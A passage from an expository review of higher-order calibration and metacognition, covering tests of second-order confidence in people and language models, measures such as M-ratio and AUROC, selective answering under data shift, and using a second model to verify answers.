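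A calibrated predictor would give each item in the split group a 50% chance of being certain to succeed and a 50% chance of being certain to fail.

Nobody observes true chances directly, but kth-order calibration is a version of higher-order calibration that can be tested with data. A predictor is kth-order calibrated if, within each set [x], the distribution it predicts for k independent results on the same item matches the actual distribution. This is ordinary calibration when k = 1 and second-order calibration when k = 2, and it approaches higher-order calibration as k grows.

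This changes what the distribution describes, which avoids the difficulty that Bengs and colleagues identified. Their learner's Q was about one coin, whose chance of heads is fixed, so no data could show what Q should be. Ahdritz and colleagues instead predict the distribution of true chances across all the items that the predictor treats alike. Those chances vary from item to item, so the prediction can be right or wrong. But the guarantee then applies only to the set on average, so it doesn't show whether a particular X-ray is one of the clear ones.

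Pairs of results determine the mean and variance of the true chances but not the full distribution. For example, they can't distinguish a group where half the items have a 30% chance and half a 70% chance from one where 84% of the items have a 50% chance and the rest are split evenly between 0% and 100%. For success-or-failure results, Ahdritz and colleagues bound the remaining error at 1/√k, where k is the number of results per item, on a scale from 0 to 2. Getting that bound down to 0.1 takes 100 results per item.

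More results per item also require more items. In each set [x], their formula asks for

2((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε²

items, where ε is the permitted error in the predicted distribution of results and δ is the chance of exceeding it. With an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, this is about 1,000 items with two results each, or 14,600 items with 100 results each.

A test of the method used 10,000 small photographs, each of which at least 50 people had assigned to one of ten categories. The image classifier had learned from one label per photograph. Half of the photographs were used to correct the classifier's output and the other half to test the corrected output. Using more labels per photograph in the correction gave better estimates of how much people disagreed, and the estimates kept improving well beyond two labels.

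The photographs where the model's uncertainty came mostly from what it had not learned tended to show objects from odd angles or in close-up, and people recognised them easily. The photographs where the uncertainty was mostly irreducible were often blurred or ambiguous. The test's ground truth was the share of people who chose each category, so the test measured how well the model predicted disagreement between people. That may differ from the chance that a label is correct.

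### How many pairs a test needs

Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, measure second-order calibration with a single number. Their predictor reports a mean chance m and a variance σ² for each item. Among the items with the same report, let η₁ be the average true chance and η₂ the average squared true chance. The second-order calibration error is

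CE₂ = E|η₁ − m| + E|η₂ − (m² + σ²)|.

If a predictor reports m = 0.5 and σ² = 0 throughout the split group, its mean is right, but η₂ is 0.5 and m² + σ² is 0.25, so the error is 0.25. Reporting σ² = 0.25 would reduce the error to zero.

The data consist of n items, each with two independent results. One result per item is enough to estimate η₁, and the share of items where both results are successes gives η₂. But if few items share a report, no method can guarantee an accurate estimate, as Gupta and colleagues found for ordinary calibration. Ahdritz and colleagues deal with this by sorting the reports into fixed bins. Ciosek and colleagues add a little random noise to both reported numbers before anyone uses them, which makes η₁ and η₂ vary smoothly enough with the report for polynomials to fit them closely.

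They prove that the expected error of the resulting estimate of CE₂ is at most a constant times (log n)^1.5/√n. They also prove that no method's worst-case error can shrink faster than 1/√n, the minimax rate. At that rate, using a hundred times as many pairs reduces the error by a factor of 10. Because of the logarithm, going from 10,000 pairs to a million reduces the upper bound by a factor of only 5.4.

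The constants in the proof are too large for the rate to be a useful guide to how many pairs to collect. With the larger of the two noise levels in the main experiment, the bound falls below 0.1 only at about eight trillion pairs. Actual performance was far better. In a simulation with a deliberately undertrained predictor, a correction based on 20,000 pairs reduced CE₂ from 0.37 to 0.04 and raised the correlation between the reported and true variances from 0.10 to 0.74. However, the simulations used a simpler fitting method than the one in the proof, so the theorem doesn't guarantee these results.

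Ciosek and colleagues don't claim that their method needs fewer pairs than a test with fixed bins. For a single bin, the arithmetic is the same as for an opinion poll. If about half the pairs are double successes, the standard error of the estimated share is 5 percentage points with 100 pairs and 1.6 with 1,000.

They also tried the correction on 300 text-labelling tasks, each with votes from 20 workers, to find the tasks where two new workers would disagree. When they could audit only 5% of the tasks, second-order correction found 46.4 disagreements per 100 audited tasks, compared with 30.9 for ordinary correction using the same two inputs and 49.8 for a perfect ranking. The votes were real, but the researchers constructed the predictor's scores so that neither input was informative alone. They also used a separate part of the data to choose settings that favoured their method. The result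 shows that the variance can matter for a decision, but it doesn't show how often it would matter with an ordinary predictor.

### Questions with one settled answer

Most questions in tests of language models have one right answer. If a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, any competent marker will mark the answer wrong. The true chance that a given answer is right is therefore either 0 or 1, as in the split group.

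Marking a settled answer twice adds no information. Both marks are "right" exactly when one is, so η₂ equals η₁, and any disagreement between two markers is a fault in the marking. The variance of the true chances is then η₁(1 − η₁), which anyone can calculate from the share of right answers. Ciosek and colleagues point out that if the predictor also reports σ² = m(1 − m), its second-order error is exactly twice its ordinary calibration error. For example, a model that gives 95% confidence on answers that are 84% right has an ordinary error of 0.11 and a second-order error of 0.22, and the second figure contains no new information.

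Pairs of different questions can show whether reliability varies between batches, provided that someone has already grouped the questions into batches. In the earlier example, a batch has an 80% chance of being 95% reliable and a 20% chance of being 40% reliable, so two answers from the same batch are both right 75.4% of the time. If the answers were independent, the figure would be 84% squared, or 70.6%. The difference comes from the variation in reliability between batches, and checking it requires many marked batches.

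The other possibility is to have the model answer the question more than once. A model that chooses its words partly at random may answer the same question correctly on some runs and not on others, so its success rate on that question can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Marked answers from two separate runs then work like two results for one item. The runs have to be separate because a second answer in the same chat can depend on the first.

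The table shows three invented models answering questions with two options.

| Model | Answers right | Two answers agree | Both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses afresh every time | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always right on half the questions, always wrong on the rest | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Always wrong | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Marked pairs distinguish all three models. Agreement alone doesn't distinguish the model that is always wrong from the one that is right on half the questions. Even on a single two-option question, two answers from a model agree 82% of the time whether its success rate is 90% or 10%. When there are more possible answers, wrong ones may vary more than right ones, and agreement can then help rank answers, as it did for Ghosh and colleagues. But someone has to mark answers to find out how well this works for a particular model and kind of question.

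Grading repeated answers to the same question can also show whether asking again is worthwhile. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each two-option question correctly, the majority of 11 separate answers is right 92% of the time. If it is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest, the majority is right only 70% of the time. Grading one answer per question would show 70% accuracy in both cases.

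Ahdritz and colleagues mention that repeated results can also come from querying a large model many times while training a smaller one to imitate it. This doesn't require knowing the right answers, and the smaller model could learn to predict accurately how much the large model's answers vary. But its predictions would be calibrated to the large model's behaviour, so when the large model gives the same wrong answer every time, the smaller one would correctly predict no variation.

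## How well people and language models judge their own confidence

Single outcomes can't train second-order confidence, but people may have some of it. A student can feel sure she failed an exam and also know that this feeling has often been wrong. Psychologists test for this ability by asking people to make a decision, rate their confidence in it, and then judge that confidence. The third step is necessary because the first two measure only first-order confidence.

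### Rating one's own confidence

Zheng, Recht and Rahnev (2023), in *Common computations for metacognition and meta-metacognition*, had people look at two squares of dots for 0.3 seconds and decide which contained more. One square always had 100 dots and the other 85. Forty people took part online, and the analysis includes 36 of them.

On 400 trials, each person said whether their confidence was high or low and then rated that confidence. If they said "high", they chose between knowing the answer for certain and just having a strong feeling. If they said "low", they chose between having no idea and having at least an inkling. "Certain" and "no idea" counted as high ratings, because both mean the person stood by the confidence they had given. On another 400 trials, the same people gave only their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 4.

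The analysis uses signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they give a particular answer. Suppose a person says "left" on 75% of the trials where the left square has more dots, and on 25% of the trials where the right square does. Their sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between these rates on the scale of a bell curve:

d′ = z(0.75) − z(0.25) = 0.67 − (−0.67) ≈ 1.35,

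where z(0.75) is the point with 75% of the curve's area below it. Someone who guessed would score zero.

Another figure, meta-d′, comes from the confidence ratings. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same pattern of high and low confidence on right and wrong answers. Dividing one by the other gives

M-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′.

A ratio of 1 means that a person's confidence reflects all the information behind their decisions, and a lower ratio means that it reflects only some of it.

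The average M-ratio was 0.96 when people gave their confidence a high rating and 0.46 when they gave it a low one, so confidence was a better guide on the trials they rated highly. Zheng and colleagues then checked whether ordinary confidence could also be used to identify these trials. They counted 1 and 4 on the four-point scale as low and high confidence with a high rating, and 2 and 3 as low and high confidence with a low rating. The M-ratios were almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.45. Accuracy and response times also matched, and the extra rating added no measurable noise. They conclude that a single mental system probably makes both judgements, at least in simple visual tasks.

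Ordinary confidence is enough to produce this result. Suppose 55% of answers are right at confidence level 1, 65% at level 2, 75% at level 3 and 90% at level 4. Accuracy then differs by 35 percentage points between the two extreme levels, 1 and 4, but by only 10 points between the two middle levels, 2 and 3. Someone with a single feeling of confidence that comes in four strengths would therefore seem to know when their confidence was informative.

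Zheng and colleagues considered whether people had treated the two questions as one four-point scale. They think this is unlikely, because people who hadn't yet seen the four-point scale gave the same results as people who had. But people can feel more than two degrees of confidence without having seen a scale, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation.

### A simple rule that gives the same result

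In *Knowing that you know that you know?*, Sherman and Seth (2024) used a similar dot task but asked for a choice instead of a rating. They presented each trial as an "exam" and had people predict their grade, from A to D. After every two exams, people picked the one where their predicted grade better matched how they had done. For example, a predicted D was a good match for a wrong answer. The analysis covers 30 people, who each saw 250 pairs.

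People's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better on the exams they picked than on the others, with an AUROC 0.04 higher. M-ratio showed no difference.

Sherman and Seth suspected that people were following a simple rule of picking the exam with the more extreme grade. An A or a D indicates less doubt than a B or a C, so anyone can apply the rule without judging how reliable their grades are. To test this, they kept only the pairs where both grades were B or C, since the rule can't decide between those. The advantage in AUROC fell to zero among the 26 people with enough such pairs.

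Another of their checks is weaker evidence. When they kept only pairs with identical grades, the advantage was no longer statistically significant, but it fell only from 0.04 to 0.03. They also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Recht and colleagues with 12 experienced observers, where the advantage fell from 0.05 to 0.04. The smaller samples made these estimates less certain, so some ability beyond the rule remains possible.

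People also picked the exam with the smaller squared gap between predicted and actual result in 68% of all pairs and 60% of pairs with identical grades. The rule about extreme grades can't explain the 60%, but first-order confidence still can. Someone who predicts two Bs may feel slightly surer of one of them. If that answer is right more often, its B will also be closer to the actual result.

To tell these explanations apart, an experiment would need cases where they predict different choices. Suppose people give 60% confidence on two types of picture, but are right 60% of the time on one type and 95% on the other. Someone with only a finer sense of which answers are right would pick the type with 95% accuracy, while someone who could judge their own confidence would pick the type where 60% confidence matches their accuracy. Mixing easy and hard pictures might produce such cases, because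 people tend to be underconfident on easy questions. Sherman and Seth gave both exams in a pair the same difficulty, so their data can't show which explanation is right.

If a confidence rating only expresses the original feeling on a finer scale, it can help someone rank which answers to trust, but it adds no independent information. It would then miss the errors that the original feeling missed, as in Fleming and Daw's model.

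### Asking a model whether it knows

Most experiments on language models have studied only first-order confidence. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) lists confidence about confidence as a direction for future research.

The usual starting point is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, published in 2022 by Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. The paper introduced two measures of self-evaluation. P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when researchers show it its own answer to a question and ask whether that answer is true. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability the model gives that it can answer a question, before it proposes any answer. The researchers trained the model to predict this using questions on which they had already marked its attempts.

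Large models did well on P(True), and better still when they saw several of their own sampled answers before judging one. On new kinds of task, P(IK) still helped to separate the questions a model could answer from those it couldn't, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Both measures are first-order, since each estimates the chance that an answer is right or would be right. Neither indicates how reliable that estimate is on an unfamiliar task.

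### An efficiency ratio that its author withdrew

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) applied signal detection theory to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 5,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 questions from Natural Questions, which people had typed into Google. The models answered every question at seven sampling temperatures, which set how randomly a model chooses its words, for a total of 224,000 answers. Confidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer, so this too is a test of first-order confidence.

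The first version of the study compared the models by M-ratio, but Cacioli later withdrew that comparison. M-ratio can only be calculated from decisions between two options. In the dot task, d′ comes from the choices between left and right, and meta-d′ comes from the confidence in those choices. A question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" doesn't involve a choice between two options, so d′ can't be calculated.

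Applying the measure to such questions anyway means treating "right answer" and "wrong answer" as the two options. Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, which keeps their ratio (the M-ratio) close to 1 regardless of the model. The remaining differences between models mostly reflected whether confidence varied more among right answers or wrong ones. The rank correlation between this imbalance and the M-ratio was 0.95.

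The replacement measures how much a model's confidence reduces the uncertainty about whether its answer is right:

information score = I(correctness; confidence) ÷ H(correctness).

H is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an answer is correct for someone who knows only the model's overall accuracy. I is how much knowing the model's confidence reduces that uncertainty. A score of 0 means that confidence gives no information about correctness, and a score of 1 means that anyone who knows the confidence can tell for certain whether the answer is correct.

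For example, suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. It has high confidence on 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and low confidence on the other 50, of which 15 are right. The uncertainty about whether an answer is right is 0.97 bits without knowing the confidence and averages 0.68 bits with it. Knowing the confidence removes 0.30 bits, for a score of about 0.30.

This score measures discrimination rather than calibration, as AUROC does, but it ignores the order of the confidences, so a model that was right mainly when its confidence was low could also score well. Cacioli checked for this and found that accuracy rose with confidence for every model on both question sets. The score ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC, so it adds little to that simpler measure in this study.

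### A second correction

The program that marked the answers was also at fault, because it accepted only exact or near-exact matches to a listed answer and so often rejected a right answer inside a longer sentence. Checked against 1,200 human judgements, it had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. In the July 2026 version, Cacioli also accepted any answer that contained a listed answer word for word, which raised agreement with the human judgements from 76% to 86%.

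| Model | Accuracy, old marking | Accuracy, new marking | Information score, old marking | Information score, new marking | Information score on Natural Questions, new marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B Base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 | 0.145 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 | 0.157 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 | 0.085 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

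All columns but the last are for TriviaQA. With the old marking, the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence seemed to be. This perfect inverse ranking depended on Mistral, whose long answers the program had often marked wrong. With the new marking, the rank correlation between accuracy and information score is −0.80 on TriviaQA and zero on Natural Questions. Four models in random order would show a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six. Cacioli no longer claims that a model's accuracy is linked to how informative its confidence is.

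Some of the surviving claims also need care. The text describes Gemma-2's confidence as the least informative on both question sets, but the table gives Mistral a lower score on Natural Questions. Human judges also found that 18.4% of the answers the new marking rejected were right, and this share differed between models by a factor of 2.4, so small differences in the table mean little.

Differences in information score matter for selecting answers. When Cacioli accepted only the half of each model's answers with the highest confidence, accuracy rose by 26 points for Llama-3 Base and by 17 points for Gemma-2. But Gemma-2 was still more accurate on the accepted answers (80.1% against 74.0%) because its accuracy was higher before selection. A user who wants right answers should therefore compare selective risk at the coverage they need, not just how informative each model's confidence is.

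Sampling temperature affected knowledge and confidence differently. Accuracy fell as the temperature rose, but between 0.3 and 1.0 the information score changed by less than 0.03 for three of the four models and by about 0.10 for the fourth, Llama-3 Base.

### Differences between subjects, and the effect of compression

The models' self-knowledge still differs by subject after both corrections. On the trivia questions, all four models had their lowest information scores in science and technology. Llama-3 Instruct scored 0.140 there and 0.350 on sports. Llama-3 Base varied less, with scores from 0.256 to 0.331. Gemma-2's score in science (0.079) was barely below its score in geography (0.084), which had been its weakest subject before the answers were re-marked.

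It is much less clear whether compressing a model changes this pattern. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) compared two versions of Llama-3 Instruct on the same 3,000 trivia questions. Quantisation saves memory by storing a model's parameters less precisely, here with about 5 bits each instead of 16.

| Subject | M-ratio, 5-bit | M-ratio, 16-bit | AUROC, 5-bit | AUROC, 16-bit |
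|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and literature | 0.606 | 1.542 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History and politics | 0.615 | 0.470 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 1.210 | 0.798 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science and technology | 1.352 | 1.436 | 0.619 | 0.643 |

Arts went from the lowest M-ratio to the highest. The study reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two versions, though the figures in its table give −0.20. The subjects' AUROC ranking was the same in both versions. Cacioli concludes that compression rearranges how efficiently the model monitors itself across subjects, but preserves the pattern in its basic ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

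The M-ratios don't support a real rearrangement. The April 2026 study uses the ratio on open questions, where it has no clear meaning. The ratio also divides by d′, which is small here (0.37 to 0.89), so any error in d′ has a larger effect on the result. And the ratio can change just as much when compression stays the same. The 5-bit version's M-ratio in science was its lowest on an earlier set of 5,000 questions, at 0.788, but its highest on the new questions, at 1.352.

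The stable AUROC ranking is better evidence, but still not strong. With 581 to 956 questions per subject, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so several of these differences could be due to chance. Both versions also answered the same questions, so any quirks in those questions would tend to produce the same order twice. Science ranks last both by AUROC here and by the corrected information score on the earlier questions, which makes that result more credible.

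Some claims in Liu and colleagues' survey come from the uncorrected version of Cacioli's work. One is that AUROC and M-ratio rank models in opposite orders, so people who rely on a model's confidence should choose a model with a high M-ratio. The replacement measure agrees with AUROC, so the reason for that advice no longer holds.

The survey also repeats a suggestion that post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, makes self-monitoring worse in science. Only one pair of models allows a comparison, and its corrected scores are consistent with this. Llama-3 Base scores 0.256 in science and the post-trained Instruct version scores 0.140, the largest drop in any subject. But the Instruct version scores higher than Base on sports and on Natural Questions as a whole, so its confidence isn't less informative everywhere.

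### People and chatbots predicting the same games

Few studies give people and models the same task. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked 502 people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard to predict American football games in the 2023–2024 season. Each person predicted one week's games and then estimated how many of those predictions would be right. The chatbots did the same every week for nine or ten weeks. Each of these first-order estimates covers a whole set of answers.

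| | Predictions that were right | Own estimate | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60.6% | 58.7% | 15.7 points |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 67.1% | 9.4 points |
| Bard | 56.7% | 65.7% | 11.2 points |

The last column shows the average size of the gap between estimate and result, regardless of which was higher. ChatGPT's average gap was significantly smaller than people's, while Bard's wasn't. Cash and colleagues take this as a sign that ChatGPT was better calibrated than people.

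ChatGPT's estimates hardly changed from week to week, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the result doesn't show that it could tell a good week from a bad one. With only 12 to 16 games a week, luck alone moves the results a lot. A forecaster who had a 66% chance of getting each game right and estimated 66% every week would still miss by about 10 points on average, so ChatGPT's gap of 9.4 points is what we would expect from a constant estimate. People's estimates varied more, with a standard deviation of 17 points, which made their average gap larger.

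Cash and colleagues also ran studies with a drawing game and factual questions, and with newer chatbots. According to Liu and colleagues, the chatbots were mostly overconfident across these tasks and, unlike people, had trouble adjusting their confidence after seeing how they had done. This makes a model's estimate of its own reliability less useful, since the model may not lower its confidence after a bad result in the same session.

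### What training improves

Training can greatly improve a model's first-order confidence. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, sampled several answers to each training question from GPT-4.1-mini and measured how often the most common answer came up. They used marked answers to work out how accurate the model was at each level of agreement, then trained it to state that accuracy as its confidence. On new questions from the same set of school mathematics problems, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Answer accuracy hardly changed.

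They also trained the model on a comparison task, picking which of two questions it was more likely to get right. This resembles Sherman and Seth's choice between exams but is still first-order, because the model compares its chances of being right, not the reliability of two confidences. The table shows how each type of training affected stated confidence on question sets not used in training. The training questions came from mathematics, trivia and academic subjects.

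| Training | AUROC: misconceptions | AUROC: medicine | AUROC: law | Calibration error: misconceptions | Calibration error: medicine | Calibration error: law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Stated confidence | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Comparisons | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

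Training on stated confidence helped in medicine and law, though less than on familiar kinds of question. On questions about common misconceptions, it improved the ranking but made calibration worse. This may be because the training taught the model to express confidence when its sampled answers agree, and a model may give the same wrong answer every time when a misconception is popular.

Training on comparisons didn't improve the ranking of stated confidences, and training on stated confidence clearly improved choosing between questions only in medicine, from 0.66 to 0.74. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines instead of improving a single sense of its own uncertainty. Training on both tasks gave the best ranking on all three new sets.

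Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar lack of transfer. But with this model, training on both tasks helped only stated confidence, and comparisons were slightly worse than after training on comparisons alone. If even two forms of first-order confidence don't reliably improve together, we can't assume that better confidence in answers brings better judgement of that confidence.

A model can also make a first-order judgement before it answers. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026), a model reads a problem and decides whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger model. To check which decision was right, the researchers let the model try each problem five times. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three did.

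They scored the decisions by macro F1. F1 is calculated separately for each of the two decisions. It combines how often the model was right when it made that decision with the share of problems calling for that decision on which the model made it. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, and a perfect score is 1. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on mathematics.

| Training | Macro F1 | Problem-solving performance compared with before |
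|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% |
| Imitating the correct decisions | 0.41 | 13.3% |
| Imitating the correct decisions with reasons | 0.65 | 95.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 100.7% |

The model itself wrote the reasons in the third row. Reinforcement learning instead rewarded the model for each correct decision and let it find its own reasoning. Across six models, reinforcement learning was usually the best method, and on average it didn't harm problem-solving. But for Qwen3-14B on science questions, it scored 0.57, compared with 0.61 for imitation with reasons.

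Agreement among five sampled answers scored 0.78 on the same mathematics problems without any training, so the trained model was only slightly more accurate. Its main advantage was that it used less computation, because it needed only about 151 tokens to decide and didn't have to write out five solutions first. Yang and colleagues also report that the ability carried over to the other subjects and datasets they tried.

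One of their comparisons shows that a model can be right about its average ability and still judge individual problems poorly. After being trained to imitate a stronger model's decisions and reasons, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems itself, and it could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its decisions were correct. It would have done better to attempt every problem, which would have been the correct decision 81.8% of the time. The version trained by reinforcement learning made the correct decision 87.8% of the time.

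Training of this kind can also change the ability the model is supposed to judge. After Qwen3-4B learned to imitate decisions on science questions, its performance on those questions fell to 20.7% of its original level. As training went on, its decisions increasingly matched the list of problems it could originally solve, although it could no longer solve many of them. Yang and colleagues therefore had every trained model attempt the test problems again before scoring its decisions.

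## What outside evidence stops the regress, and when it fails

Training can improve a model's judgement of itself, but someone still has to check answers to measure how good that judgement has become. Checked answers can also stop the regress of doubts about a selector, because people can count its mistakes instead of relying on another judgement of its reliability.

### Counting the selector's mistakes

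Suppose again that the selector classifies 90% of each kind of question correctly, with 300 questions of kind A and 700 of kind B, but the user doesn't know the 90% figure or even that there are two kinds. They mark a random sample of 340 accepted answers and find 285 right, or 83.8%. The accuracy of all the accepted answers is then probably between about 80% and 87%.

Like any track record, this count already includes the mistakes of the model, the selector and any further checks, so no estimate needs another to back it up. The user can calculate the remaining uncertainty, which comes from the sample size.

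The user still has to trust that the marks are right and that the new answers are exchangeable with the checked ones, meaning that both are drawn in the same way. An auditor can ensure exchangeability for past answers by sampling at random from everything the selector accepted last month. For next month's answers, it is an assumption about what people will ask and which versions of the model and selector will be running. Ordinary records can count for or against that assumption, without relying on the model's assessment of itself.

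### When the mix of questions changes

The assumption can fail even if the model and the selector don't change, as in the earlier case where the number of kind A questions falls from 300 to 100 out of 1,000.

| | 300 of kind A, 700 of kind B | 100 of kind A, 900 of kind B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers of kind A | 270 | 90 |
| Accepted answers of kind B | 70 | 90 |
| Right answers among those accepted | 284.5 | 121.5 |
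| Accuracy of accepted answers | 83.7% | 67.5% |
| Coverage | 34% | 18% |

The old count was accurate for the old questions. Checking more of them would only make the user surer of 83.7%, which is now 16 points too high.

Here the user can get a warning from coverage without marking any answers. If a share a of the questions is of kind A, the selector accepts 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) of all questions, so a coverage of 18% means that a is 10%. A user who had recorded the kind of each checked answer could then reweight the old results, counting each answer of kind A as one third of an answer and each of kind B as nine sevenths. This gives the correct 67.5%. The unequal weights make the estimate less precise, as if the user had checked about 222 answers instead of 340.

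*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar warning for language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as which department should handle a customer's message. The detector counts how often the model picks each option in a window of 50 decisions and compares these counts with the usual frequencies. It caught 95 to 99% of the changes in the mix of correct options that detectors based on confidence or on the text's similarity to earlier inputs had missed.

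Neither the warning nor the reweighting works when the questions within a kind change. Suppose the new questions of kind B are also harder, and the model gets 20% of them right instead of 40%. The selector still accepts 18% of all questions and the reweighted estimate is still 67.5%, but the true accuracy is 57.5%. The user can find this out only by checking new answers. The ranking of answers can also get worse, as it did in Rabanser and Papernot's tests on altered pictures.

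### Guarantees when the data change

Setting a separate threshold for each kind of question is one way to protect against a changing mix. If the error rate among accepted answers is below 10% for every kind, it is below 10% for any mixture of them. But the user has to know each question's kind when it arrives, and the selector in the example can only estimate it.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how many checked answers this protection requires. Suppose the error limit is 10% and the true error rate is 5%. A user with one group must check 179 accepted answers to have an 80% chance of proving that the limit holds. With 50 groups, the user must check 450 in each, or 22,500 in total. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the 50 groups needs 13,407. A selector can therefore be safe in every group even when its user has no realistic way to prove it. The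 proof also applies only while the questions within each group stay the same.

Often nobody has sorted the questions into kinds. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) handles this by giving more weight to checked questions whose text resembles the new ones. It proves bounds that apply even when the checked and new questions come from different subjects, and in tests on MMLU its results were closer to the target than the standard method's. The bounds concern how often a set of candidate answers contains the right one, not the error rate among accepted answers. The weighting also helps only if the model is about equally reliable on questions with similar text.

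Saeed and colleagues accept that no guarantee is possible for a kind of change in the data that nobody has seen, so they count how often their method fails. They trained a score to predict errors, using ordinary questions and two practice sets that differed from them. They then chose a threshold meant to keep the error rate below 10%, with 90% confidence, and tested it on other changed data. The error rate exceeded 10% in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, compared with 5 to 15 for a threshold on the probability of the model's chosen option and 9 to 14 for a standard conformal method. The trained score did well, since a valid procedure could still fail in about 2.7 of 27 tests on average even if the data had not changed. But these results cover only the changes they tried, and the next change may be different. One of their test sets removes the correct option from the list, which makes every answer wrong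 however confident the model is.

They also found that unfamiliarity is an unreliable sign of error. When they included an input's distance from familiar data in the score, the score learned from the practice sets that the model usually answers distant inputs wrongly. This held for some new data, but some unfamiliar inputs were easy, and the model confidently gave wrong answers to some knowledge questions that looked familiar. They therefore used distance only to choose the threshold, which made little difference to the results.

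A stronger claim comes from Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Universal Verification*, who describes his confidence estimates as remarkably robust to changed data. A classifier usually turns its raw scores z into probabilities with a fixed formula. He replaces it with

probability of class i = (2 + q)^(d × zᵢ) ÷ Σ (2 + q)^(d × z_c),

where the sum is over all classes c. To find q, one goes through the training examples from the nearest outward and counts how many in a row the model classified correctly and in the same class as the new input. The other quantity, d, falls from 1 to 0 as the new input gets further from the training data. With two classes and raw scores of 2 and 0, confidence is 80% if q is 0 and d is 1. It rises to 99% if q is 8, and falls to 50% if the input is further away than any in the checked data.

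Unlike distance alone, q accounts for whether the model was right on similar examples. But the mathematical result behind Schmaltz's rule for accepting answers assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the checked data, so the claim of robustness depends on his own experiments. He also works for Reexpress AI, which publishes the software.

### Changing only the wording

A prompt's wording can also change while its meaning stays the same. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such changes affect a model's confidence. They used 11 models from 2024 and 2025, ten ways of measuring confidence and four sets of factual questions. They kept each question the same but worded the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They then measured how much confidence varied among versions that led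 to answers with the same meaning.

Confidence varied little across rewordings of the instruction. On science questions, the standard deviation averaged about 1 percentage point for stated confidence and 6 points for token probability, though 6 points can still move an answer across a selector's threshold. Kim and Kang found much larger changes in token confidence, but they compared a bare question with a full prompt, a bigger change than rewording an instruction.

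Steady confidence isn't necessarily accurate. A model that always reported 95% confidence would show no variation between instructions, however often it was wrong. On PopQA, stated confidence varied by only about 2 points between instructions, but its calibration error was 0.61.

Xia and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each question to test whether confidence changes with an answer's meaning. On the science questions, stated confidence differed by only about 3 points more between conflicting answers than between equivalent ones. At most one of two conflicting answers to such a question is normally right, so the confidence seems to depend mostly on the question. In a simulation, they showed that a score based only on a question's difficulty can have a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score can help choose which questions to trust a model on, but it can't catch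 a wrong answer to an easy question.

### Another model as the outside check

Checking answers by hand takes a lot of work, so many selectors use a second model to check them instead. The second model helps more when it makes different mistakes from the first.

An early version used the second model's confidence. Because the companies behind GPT-4 and Claude didn't give users token probabilities in 2023, *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) used the probabilities of other models, often weaker ones, to decide which of GPT-4's answers to trust. On 12 question sets, with accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage, GPT-4's stated confidence scored 80.5%, about 7 points better than accepting answers at random. Combining it with another model's probabilities raised the score to 84.6%, so the second model added some information. But a weaker model's confidence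 may mostly reflect how hard a question is for any model, in which case it would miss mistakes that both models make confidently. Saeed and colleagues cite a finding by Rao and Callison-Burch that models built to choose between options tend to be wrong on the same items as the language models used to judge them.

#### Making a model defend its answer

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) uses a second model to check the first model's answers. The first model, the "prover", gives an answer and supports it with three to five separate claims. The second, the "verifier", accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges its weakest claim, which the prover must then defend. The trusted subset is the set of answers that the verifier accepts and the prover never changes.

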